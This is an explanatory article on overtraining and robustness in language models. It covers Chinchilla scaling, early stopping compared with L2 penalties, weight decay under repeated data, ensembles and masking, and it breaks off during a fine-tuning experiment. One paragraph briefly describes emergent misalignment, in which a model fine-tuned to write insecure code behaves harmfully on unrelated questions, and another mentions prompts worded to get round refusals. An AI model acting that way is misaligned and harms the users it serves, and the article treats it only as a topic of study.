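# Overtraining and robustness: does stopping training earlier, or limiting how closely a language model fits its data, make it generalise better?

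## What do overfitting, overtraining and robustness mean for a language model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. Training adjusts numbers called the model's parameters, or weights. *Overfitting* means fitting the training data in ways that worsen performance on held-out data from the same source. *Overtraining* means training past a stated reference point, which may or may not do harm. *Robustness* is how well performance holds under a stated change, such as an unfamiliar kind of input or an alteration of the weights. A model can be overtrained almost a hundredfold by one common measure without overfitting, and neither fact determines how robust it is.

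### How training works and how developers measure it

Developers usually build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and an optimiser adjusts the weights after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pre-trained model further on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and the optimiser shifts the weights toward answers with high grades. Everything after pre-training is usually called post-training. Meta (2024) lists SFT and proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method, among the parts of post-training for its Llama 3 models.

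Pre-training and SFT both adjust the model to reduce its loss. If the model gave the correct next token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of about 2.08 and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. The average over the training text is the training loss, and the average over text that the developers set aside is the validation loss. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. An epoch is one full pass over the training data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Overfitting shows up as a training loss that keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise.

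A validation loss means little if the held-out text has leaked into the training set. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave this warning about their own model, Chinchilla. It was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, the older model they compared it with, so they put more weight on tests where leakage was less of a concern. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, removed the 0.16% of training documents that shared a paragraph with their outside benchmark.

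### Three reference points for overtraining

The best-known reference point comes from budgeting. Hoffmann and colleagues asked how large a model should be, and how much text it should see, if the amount of computation is fixed. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

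where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that remains even for an ideal predictor, because nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the price of a finite model and the third the price of finite training. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so under a fixed budget a larger model means fewer tokens, and the best split lies where shifting computation from one to the other no longer pays. Their estimate was that N and D should grow in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter: 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters, 205 billion for one of 10 billion. They then tested the prediction. Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and the same training computation, scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%.

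Recent small models are far above this ratio. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter, which is roughly 94 times the ratio of 20. (Meta puts the compute-optimal amount for a model this size at about 200 billion tokens, and by that figure the multiple is 75.) The table compares that model with some others, using token counts from Hoffmann and colleagues; Meta; Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*; and Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*.

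| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 1.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 1.8 trillion | 257 | 13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 94 |

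Llama-3-8B is not an outlier. Huang and colleagues checked 257 base models whose developers state both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the median number of training tokens per parameter was about 6,800 for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

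In the loss formula, increasing D with N held fixed always lowers L, by less and less, toward a floor of E + A/N^a. Meta reported that its 8B model was still improving at 15 trillion tokens. Overtraining in this sense does waste training computation. Llama-3-8B took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, which at 20 tokens per parameter would be enough to train a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. That larger model should reach a lower loss, but it would need almost ten times as much computation for every token it produces. Developers who expect heavy use therefore overtrain small models on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade as common, and Meta gives the same reason for its own choice.

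The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is a convention with some evidence behind it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the original analysis were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, refitted the law under three readings of them, and got a ratio near 20 each time. Other studies report different ratios. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an optimum of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two newer collections of web text. Grattafiori and colleagues describe their 405B model, trained on 39 tokens per parameter, as approximately compute-optimal by their own scaling laws. The widest gap is in *Skaling*, where Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) compare estimates from the same set of training runs, extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 operations. The Chinchilla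 formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while their own formula and a direct estimate from the runs give 20 to 40.

Loss also changes little near the optimum. In the *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) experiments, most of the differences in loss between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter were within the 0.35% variation between repeated runs. So it makes little sense to call a model overtrained at 30 tokens per parameter. Llama-3-8B, at 1,875, can safely be called overtrained, since even if the optimum were 380, it would have been trained on about five times as many tokens.

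All of this can happen without overfitting. When a model passes over its text only once, the loss on each batch is measured before the model trains on it, so memorising a passage cannot lower the loss recorded for it. The training loss therefore also measures performance on unseen text. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the test loss because none of their runs exhausted the corpus. Web text contains repetition, however, so later batches are only approximately unseen, and the estimate applies only to text from the same source.

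When training data are repeated, overtraining is measured from a different reference point, the lowest validation loss. A model that sees the same documents repeatedly can eventually reduce its training loss by memorising their details, and after some number of epochs its validation loss starts to rise. Training beyond that minimum is both overtraining and overfitting, although in the cases known as double descent and grokking, the held-out results later improve again.

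In fine-tuning, overtraining means continuing past the point where the model has learned the task. Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough to train on for several epochs, and further training may leave validation loss on the task flat, or even lower it slightly, while the model gets worse at other things. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities *forgetting*. A validation set drawn from the fine-tuning task cannot detect it, so a fine-tuned model can do well on its own held-out data and still be overtrained.

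### Robust to what

A claim that a model is robust is incomplete unless it specifies what change the model is robust to. The most familiar kind is a change in the inputs. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and those that don't are called out-of-distribution (OOD). For example, a contract is OOD for a model fine-tuned to summarise news reports. Overfitting is judged on held-out data from the *same* source as the training data, so a model that hasn't overfitted may still do badly on OOD data. The fine-tuning literature also uses the term more loosely. Springer and colleagues, for example, count ten common benchmarks of reasoning, question answering and general knowledge as OOD because they are unrelated to the fine-tuning task. The base model may have been good at all of them before fine-tuning, so a drop in that "OOD performance" is closer to forgetting than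 to failing at something new.

Adversarial inputs, which someone has searched for to make the model fail, are a harsher test. An example is a prompt worded to get round the model's refusals. Average performance is a poor guide to how well a model resists these attacks, since the attacker chooses which inputs to try and needs only one to work.

The weights can change too. Developers fine-tune a model after pre-training, and they often quantise it, which changes the weights slightly by storing them with fewer bits. Springer and colleagues ran a simple test of robustness to weight changes by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the perplexity rose. The result depends on *sharpness*, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move. They report that noise of a fixed size raises perplexity more the longer the model has been pre-trained, which they call *progressive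 sensitivity*. They use *catastrophic overtraining* for longer pre-training that improves the base model but makes it perform worse after it is modified.

The last concern is how a model behaves outside the task it was trained on, which covers what it does as much as what it can do. The starkest example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, behaves harmfully on unrelated questions. The loss is a poor guide to this kind of behaviour. Chinchilla predicts text better than Gopher on every part of the test collection that Hoffmann and colleagues used, yet an automatic classifier gave the two models nearly the same average toxicity scores (0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher) across 25,000 unprompted samples from each.

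### Early stopping as an algorithm

Regularisation is any constraint that limits how closely a model fits its training data. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), describes its purpose as reducing error on new inputs, even if error on the training data rises. Early stopping is perhaps the simplest regulariser. The developer uses a measurement on held-out data to decide when to end training or which earlier checkpoint to go back to. Teaching materials from LMU Munich and Duke University give essentially the same procedure.

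1. Split the data, for instance two parts for training and one for validation.
2. Train on the first part, and compute the validation loss at regular intervals.
3. Save the weights whenever the validation loss reaches a new low.
4. Stop once a set number of evaluations, called the patience, has gone by without a new low.
5. Return the saved weights, which are older than the final ones.

Suppose the validation losses are 2.30, 2.21, 2.18, 2.19 and 2.20, and the patience is two. Training ends after the fifth evaluation, and the developer keeps the third checkpoint. Patience matters because validation loss fluctuates in practice, so a rule that stopped training at the first rise would often be responding to noise. The method requires no change to the model, but it does require computation for the evaluations, storage for the best checkpoint, and validation data that is held out of training.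 Lecture slides from Princeton University describe two ways to use that data afterwards. The developer can retrain on all the data for the number of epochs found in the first run, or continue from the saved weights with all the data until the validation loss falls below what the training loss was at the stopping point.

The rule depends only on the quantity in step 2. In a single pass over fresh text, the validation loss normally keeps falling, so training never reaches the patience limit and the rule doesn't stop it. In fine-tuning, the rule will stop a run that overfits the task, but it won't detect forgetting unless the developer also measures abilities outside the task.

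### Why stopping early resembles an L2 penalty

Early stopping looks like a rule about time, but in a simple case it does nearly the same thing as a penalty on large weights. Take one direction in the space of weights and suppose that the training loss along it is a parabola with curvature λ and its lowest point at w*. The slope at w is λ(w − w*), so a gradient-descent step of size η multiplies the remaining distance to w* by (1 − ηλ). Starting from zero, after t steps the weight has covered the fraction

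1 − (1 − ηλ)^t

of the way to w*. Ridge regression never stops early. It adds an L2 penalty, (α/2)w², to the loss and goes all the way to the new minimum, which lies at the fraction

λ/(λ + α).

Both fractions are close to 1 where the curvature is large and close to 0 where it is small. For small λ they are approximately ηtλ and λ/α, which are equal when α = 1/(ηt). Training for more steps therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty.

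With η = 0.1 and t = 20, the matching penalty is α = 0.5. In a direction with λ = 1, gradient descent goes 88% of the way to fitting the data, and ridge regression goes 67% of the way. In a direction with λ = 0.01, both go only 2% of the way. Both methods therefore fit most of the strong patterns in the data and almost none of the weak ones.

That selectivity helps because the faint directions are where noise does most damage. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, write out the expected squared error for linear regression with infinitely small steps. For a direction with curvature λ and true value b, after training time T (the counterpart of ηt), it is

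b² e^(−2Tλ) + (σ²/n) (1 − e^(−Tλ))²/λ

where σ² is the variance of the noise and n the number of examples. The first term is signal that the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks with time. The second is noise that the model has already absorbed, and it grows toward σ²/(nλ), a limit a hundred times higher at λ = 0.01 than at λ = 1. Somewhere between the two lies the best moment to stop. With more data the noise term shrinks and that moment moves later, so early stopping should matter most when examples are few.

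Even in this setting, early stopping and ridge match only approximately. Ali and colleagues show that no single choice of α makes them equal in every direction. Early stopping imposes a separate penalty for each direction, which in the worked example is 0.14 where λ = 1 and 0.49 where λ = 0.01, while ridge's penalty is 0.5 throughout. The practical gap is small. With α = 1/T, the error of early stopping is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge, and with both at their best settings, the average ratio is between 1 and 1.22.

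Whether early stopping or an explicit penalty such as ridge is better depends on whether constant factors count. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, ignore constant factors and find that early-stopped gradient descent is always about as good as ridge, while ridge can be far worse. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) counts constant factors and finds that a well-chosen explicit penalty comes close to the best attainable error, while early stopping generally cannot. The two results are compatible, and neither gives a reason to expect much from switching methods on an ordinary problem.

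The likeness is only a guide for neural networks. Their loss is not a parabola, and its curvature changes as the weights move, so there is no fixed λ to put into the formula. Even for linear regression, *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) needs a matrix of p(p + 1)/2 numbers to recover the penalty that early stopping imposes on p weights. For a thousand weights, that is about half a million numbers. Training on small random batches also adds noise that the derivation leaves out. In linear regression, Wu and colleagues find that neither full gradient descent nor one-pass stochastic descent is better on every problem. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, and this changes the directions the model fits first.

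The derivation also starts from zero weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights. Stopping fine-tuning early therefore keeps the model near its pre-trained weights, while an L2 penalty pulls the weights toward zero. Early stopping in fine-tuning is closer to a penalty on the distance from the pre-trained weights.

### Weight decay, dropout and learning-rate schedules

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by a fraction equal to the learning rate (the step size) times a decay coefficient. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to the L2 penalty. Under Adam the two differ, because Adam rescales the penalty along with the rest of the gradient. AdamW, the variant Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, applies the shrinkage separately. If each step removes one part in ten thousand, an update's contribution to the weights fades over roughly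 ten thousand steps. Huang and colleagues tune this fading time, measured as a fraction of the training run, instead of the decay coefficient.

Dropout switches off a new random set of the network's units at each update, so that the model cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. All units are active when the trained model is used. The Princeton slides give typical dropout probabilities of 0.2 for inputs and 0.5 for hidden units.

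A learning-rate schedule sets the step size during training. Learning-rate decay is the planned reduction in that step size, usually steepest near the end. A cosine schedule raises the rate briefly, then lowers it along half a cosine wave. Chinchilla's schedule lowered it to a tenth of the peak. The length of a cosine schedule must be fixed in advance, and Hoffmann and colleagues got the best final loss when it roughly matched the number of training tokens. A warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the rate, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. Huang and colleagues lowered it over the last 20% of the run. With this schedule, a developer can produce a finished model from any point in the constant phase by running the decay from there. In seven comparisons, models produced this way had losses within 0.0012 of those from separately tuned runs.

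Learning-rate schedules complicate early stopping. A checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run has a worse loss than a model whose schedule was planned to end at that point, because the checkpoint's learning rate is still high. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used losses from the middle of long schedules, which made short training look less effective than it is and contributed to the advice to build larger models on relatively little text. Comparisons between methods can also reverse late in a run. In Hoffmann and colleagues' tests, AdamW overtook Adam only about 80% of the way through the cosine schedule and finished notably ahead, so a developer who compared them halfway through would have picked the worse optimiser.

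## When does pre-training overfit, and how much regularisation does scale call for?

Pre-training seldom overfits when the model sees each document only once. It can overfit once the developer runs short of new text and repeats documents, and it does so sooner when the model has many parameters per unique token. Such shortages are likely to become more common. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% each year while the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold each year. The supply is smaller still for mathematics, code and languages with little written text.

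Repetition causes trouble because it rewards memorising the exact wording of documents, which does nothing for new text, and a larger model can memorise more. (Repeated passes are routine in fine-tuning too, but the main worry there is forgetting.)

### What a repeated token is worth

An early formula for repeated data treats each repeated token as a fresh token that has lost some of its value. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data,

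D̂ = U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and R* a fitted constant. When R is small, D̂ is close to U(1 + R), so a repeated token counts almost as much as a new one. However large R becomes, D̂ never exceeds U(1 + R*). A second formula of the same shape discounts parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for U tokens.

The number of passes that remain useful depends on R*. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, refitted this constant to the 2023 runs and got 23.8. With that value, four passes over a dataset are worth one pass over 3.8 times as much new text, and sixteen passes are worth about 12 times as much. On their own runs R* was 7.8, which lowers these figures to 3.5 and 7.6. Both fits support the 2023 conclusion that modest repetition is only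 slightly less useful than new text, and in both, sixteen passes are worth much less than sixteen times the data.

In this formula, more passes over the data can only lower the loss or leave it level, but in real runs they can raise it. According to Kim and colleagues, the 2023 study acknowledged this discrepancy and fitted the formula without most of the runs that had overfitted.

### When another pass does harm

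Lovelace and colleagues give repeated tokens full credit as data and then charge for the overfitting separately:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P · R · N/U

The last term, which is new, grows with the number of repeat passes, R, and with the number of parameters per unique token. When R is zero, the term vanishes, leaving the ordinary Chinchilla formula. The fit used models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. With one extra constant, P, the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula. A version with four extra constants accounts for 99%. In that version the penalty grows as R to the power 1.675, so each additional pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

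The table uses the four-constant version of the formula, with their fitted constants, for a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens. The formula's other two terms don't change with the number of passes over the data.

| Passes | Cost of limited data | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 1.406 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.033 | 0.810 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 0.713 |
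| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.914 |

Going from eight passes to sixteen lowers the loss from limited data by 0.15 but adds 0.35 from overfitting. Stopping at eight would have been better, although sixteen passes are still far better than one.

A developer with computation to spare could also build a larger model. The penalty also rises with the number of parameters, N, but only as N to the power 1.345. At a fixed compute budget, the number of parameters times the number of passes is constant, so training a larger model for fewer passes makes the penalty smaller. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. The Chinchilla formula gave an optimum of 700 million parameters and ten passes, and that model reached a perplexity of 20.44. The 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, for a perplexity of 19.34. Their own formula gave 2.2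 billion parameters and three passes, for 17.73.

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite, smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to constants that the 2023 study took from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. With those constants, the 2023 formula explains 71% of the variation in that study's own single-pass runs, compared with 99% after refitting. The refitted formula also favours larger models. This explanation is convincing because it uses the 2023 study's own data and formula.

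### Weight decay thirty times the usual

Kim and colleagues studied how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They trained models of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal model for that much text would have 10 million parameters, so the largest model was 140 times that size.

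At the customary weight decay of 0.1, neither more epochs nor more parameters helped for long. Adding epochs to the 300-million-parameter model lowered the validation loss at first and then raised it, while the training loss kept falling. Adding parameters improved the loss by less than 0.1 over a tenfold increase in size, even with the learning rate and the number of epochs retuned for each model, and the largest model did worse than the one with 600 million parameters. (The largest had fewer layers, 16 against 24, which may have contributed.)

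They then tuned weight decay together with the other two settings, changing one at a time until no single change helped. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings the loss fell steadily with size, following 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The best model at the usual weight decay had reached 3.75. The 3.43 is the loss the formula predicts as model size grows without limit. It is extrapolated from four model sizes, though it varied by at most 0.02 across three random seeds. A firmer result is that the standard recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model they trained.

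Tuning weight decay only once, on a small model, doesn't work. When the larger models used the smallest model's value of 0.8, loss no longer fell consistently with size.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the search with a somewhat different architecture, a different learning-rate schedule and 10% dropout. The weight decay values that worked best for them show what the right amount depends on.

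| Parameters | 100 million unique tokens | 200 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 140 million | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 257 million | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 664 million | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The best weight decay rises with model size and falls with dataset size. Doubling both leaves it roughly unchanged, at 0.4 for 72 million parameters on 100 million tokens, 140 million on 200 million, and 257 million on 400 million. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern, with the best weight decay staying around 0.8 when the ratio of parameters to tokens was fixed. So a large number of parameters per unique token calls for more regularisation, but scale alone doesn't. Llama-3-8B is at the opposite extreme from these models, with 1,875 training tokens per parameter, and these results don't suggest that it needed a weight decay of 3.

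### What strong weight decay costs when text is plentiful

Strong weight decay makes a model worse if it sees its text only once. Lovelace and colleagues fitted separate formulas for weight decays of 0.1 and 1.0 and found a higher single-pass loss at 1.0 for every compute budget. For 250 million parameters and 6 billion tokens, a roughly compute-optimal run, their constants give a loss of 2.82 at 0.1 and 2.97 at 1.0. But the higher weight decay also lowers the overfitting coefficient, P, by about 70%. At a weight decay of 3.0, P falls by a factor of 29, but the estimated floor of the loss, E, rises from 1.84 to 2.79.

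The best weight decay therefore depends on how much computation the developer has for each unique token. The next table gives the training budgets, in arithmetic operations, at which each weight decay starts to outperform the next lower one.

| Unique tokens | 0.5 overtakes 0.1 | 1.0 overtakes 0.5 | 3.0 overtakes 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.5 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 3.0 × 10^18 |
| 200 million | 9.0 × 10^17 | 3.8 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^19 |
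| 400 million | 2.7 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 | not in the range studied |

A budget of 5 × 10^18 operations is enough to train a model of about 700 million parameters for six passes over 200 million unique tokens. With that much text, the budget falls between the crossovers at 3.8 × 10^18 and 1.6 × 10^19, so the best of the four settings is 1.0. With half as much text, the same budget is past the last crossover, and the best setting is 3.0. With twice as much text, the best setting is 0.5.

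New training runs broadly confirmed the predictions. With 250 million unique tokens, weight decays of 0.1 and 1.0 were predicted to perform equally well at about 3 × 10^18 operations, and their perplexities there were close, at 23.38 and 22.93. At 10^19 operations they were 23.13 and 20.34, but part of that gap comes from a bad extrapolation. For a weight decay of 0.1, the formula put the best model size at 3 billion parameters, three times the size of the largest model it was fitted to. A model of that size did slightly worse than a 700-million-parameter model trained with half the computation, which reached 22.91. Even that is much worse than the 20.34 reached with a weight decay of 1.0.

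Weight decay coefficients don't carry over from one study to another, because the shrinkage at each step also depends on the learning rate. Lovelace and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0002 throughout, so a weight decay of 1.0 removed 0.02% of each weight per step at the peak. Kim and colleagues combined a learning rate of 0.001 with a weight decay of 3.2 for their largest model, which removes 0.32%. Because Lovelace and colleagues didn't retune the learning rate for each weight decay, some of the harm they measured in single-pass training may be avoidable.

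### Stopping early or regularising and training on

Kim and colleagues tuned their standard recipe by choosing the number of epochs with the best validation loss. This is a favourable test of early stopping, because each candidate run gets its own full learning-rate schedule, so their results compare early stopping fairly with stronger regularisation. With a weight decay of 0.1, the best run for the 300-million-parameter model lasted 8 epochs. With a weight decay of 1.6, the best run lasted 16 epochs and reached a validation loss of 3.57, lower than the 3.75 of the best standard model of any size.

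Xu and colleagues found a larger gap. With 664 million parameters and 100 million training tokens, a model stopped at the best number of epochs had a loss of 3.82, while one trained with strong weight decay had a loss of 3.37. But they tuned the learning rate only for the strongly regularised model, so the comparison favours weight decay. Training on the data only once is much worse than either method. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model had a loss of 5.30 after a single pass and 3.34 after 16 passes with regularisation.

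In pre-training, weight decay moves the best stopping point later and lowers the loss there. Linear regression is therefore a poor guide, because early stopping and an L2 penalty have nearly the same effect in that setting. Early stopping is still useful in pre-training, since the regularised models also needed a limit on the number of epochs.

Strong weight decay also makes a stopping rule easier to misuse. In Kim and colleagues' runs, the loss under strong weight decay fell much more slowly at first, then dropped quickly near the end and fell below the loss under weak weight decay. As with Adam and AdamW, a comparison halfway through would have favoured the wrong run. Validation loss may also start rising too early to be the right signal for stopping. In their tests, benchmark scores began to suffer after about twice as many epochs as validation loss did.

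### Averaging several models

With unlimited computation, combining several models makes better use of a fixed dataset than training one ever larger model. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, with different starting weights and data orders, and averaged their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Combining just three models of 300 million parameters gave a loss below 3.43, the estimated minimum for a single model of unlimited size. Following earlier theoretical work, Kim and colleagues suggest that a single model tends to learn only one of several features that would each predict the text, while independently trained models learn different ones.

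The best ensemble members were more overfitted than the best single model. Doubling the epochs and halving the weight decay from the best settings for a single 300-million-parameter model raised its validation loss from 3.57 to 3.71, but lowered the estimated minimum loss for an ensemble of such models from 3.34 to 3.27. Averaging cancels much of what each member has wrongly learned from noise, so each can fit the data more closely. How much to limit a model's fit therefore depends on whether it will be used alone or in an ensemble.

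As both the size and number of models go to infinity, the estimated floor is 3.17. The study's headline figure is that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach this floor. Nobody can train that infinite ensemble, and the estimate extrapolates from an extrapolation. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, corresponds to a 3.75-fold saving in text. Savings were similar in experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest that they would persist with more text, though the authors expect the fits to be noisy.

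An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as a single model. *Distillation* avoids this by training a new model on text that the ensemble has generated, here mixed with the original data. A single distilled model of 300 million parameters reached a loss of 3.36, against 3.32 for the eight-model ensemble, keeping 83% of the ensemble's gain. In a similar test with a single model as the teacher, leaving the original data out of the mixture raised the student's loss from 3.44 to 4.07.

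Ensembling also helped when Kim and colleagues continued pre-training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With the reference settings, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 30.6%. Smaller batches and repeated epochs raised it to 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight such models reached 40.6%. Training once on the full 73 billion tokens with the reference settings gave 39.2%. Weight decay did not help here, possibly because it pulls the model's weights toward zero and so away from the values it had already learned.

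### Hiding random tokens

Random masking hides some of the input, which makes exact wording harder to memorise. Interest in it as a regulariser came from masked diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens at random positions instead of always predicting the next one. Two studies from 2025 had found that these models outperform ordinary ones on repeated data. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result at 257 million parameters and a weight decay of 0.1, with losses of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. Most of the reported advantage had come from comparing against an ordinary model with too little regularisation. (The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the loss, so the small remaining difference doesn't show which is better.)

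They then added masking to ordinary next-token training. For each sequence x, the method draws a masking rate between 0 and 50%, hides that share of the tokens to make a second version x̃, and minimises

L(x) + 0.4 · L(x̃)

where L is the usual next-token loss. The finished model works exactly as before, but each training step needs two forward passes. With 100 million unique tokens and strong weight decay already in place, masking lowered the validation loss at all five sizes from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and for every one of five random seeds. The gain was about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest, where the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. On a code dataset, for which they did no further tuning, it lay between 0.008 and 0.020.

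These are small improvements next to those from weight decay, but they are consistent, and they do come on top of it. To express them as an amount of data, Xu and colleagues needed a formula for the best loss attainable with N parameters and U unique tokens. The Chinchilla form fits badly here because it adds the two costs separately, so the benefit of more text comes out the same for every model size. In their experiments, larger models benefited more. Their alternative is

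L = E + (A/N^r + B/U^(r/(1+a)))^(a/r)

where the larger of the two inner terms dominates, so a model that is too small gains little from extra text. With the same number of fitted constants, its typical error was 0.008, against 0.027 for the Chinchilla form. By this formula, masking is worth about 1.3 times as much unique text for datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens.

### How far the gains reach beyond validation loss

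Nearly all of this evidence is validation loss on text from the same source as the training data, and the models are small. The searches for the best weight decay covered models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trained a few test models of up to 5 billion parameters, but fitted their formula to models of about 1 billion or fewer. No repeated dataset in the from-scratch experiments exceeded 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what Meta used for Llama-3-8B.

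Benchmark results give some evidence that the gains extend beyond validation loss. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by validation loss alone and looked at benchmarks only at the end of the project, so they could not have tuned to the tests. On three sets of questions about science and everyday physics, their best ensemble beat the best model with ordinary weight decay by over 9% on average. Much of that gain came from averaging the models' predictions, since the ensemble scored 64.4% and the single 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay scored 60.7%.

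The other two studies are less informative on this point. Lovelace and colleagues averaged 19 tasks and reported bits per byte, which is lower when the model assigns the correct answers a higher probability. They trained two of their configurations twice. Perplexity barely changed between runs, but one configuration's score moved from 1.45 to 1.47 and the other's from 1.30 to 1.36. Many of the differences between settings are also 0.06 or less. The largest gap, 1.52 against 1.36 in favour of strong weight decay at 10^19 operations, is less likely to be due to chance. Xu and colleagues report that masking raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the model without masking scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. On SciQ, a science test, the gain of 2.2 points is little more than the uncertainty in each score.

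None of this work tests robustness to adversarial inputs or to altered weights, and whether strong weight decay helps or hinders later fine-tuning is a separate question. Lovelace and colleagues use "robustness to data repetition" to mean that validation loss worsens less when training text repeats. Xu and colleagues' study of individual tokens comes closest to testing robustness to unfamiliar inputs. They selected the positions where masking helped most, all in held-out text of the same kind as the training data, and found that the missing word was often a common one, such as "and" or "of", following a rare name, a mixture of scripts or garbled web text.

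## Can longer pre-training make a model harder to fine-tune?

It can, at least in small models with thousands of training tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of the same model's pre-training and found that, past a certain point, later checkpoints produced worse fine-tuned models. The base model was still improving, so a developer who looks only at its validation loss or benchmark scores would miss the problem.

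Springer and colleagues call the token budget at which this catastrophic overtraining begins the *inflection point*.

### Fine-tuning checkpoints from one training run

An experiment like this requires models whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout pre-training. Springer and colleagues took six checkpoints from each of three such models.

| Model | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Tokens per parameter at the last |
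|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.04 trillion tokens | 3.1 trillion | about 3,100 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.08 trillion | 3.9 trillion | about 560 |
| Amber-7B | 0.12 trillion | 1.3 trillion | about 190 |

They fine-tuned the checkpoints in three ways. They trained on the preferred responses from Anthropic-HH, which contains 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They also trained on 200,000 examples drawn at random from TULU, a mixture of instruction-following data. Finally, they used LLaVA, a method for teaching a language model to handle images. It first trains an adapter between an image model and the language model, then fine-tunes the whole model on instructions about pictures.

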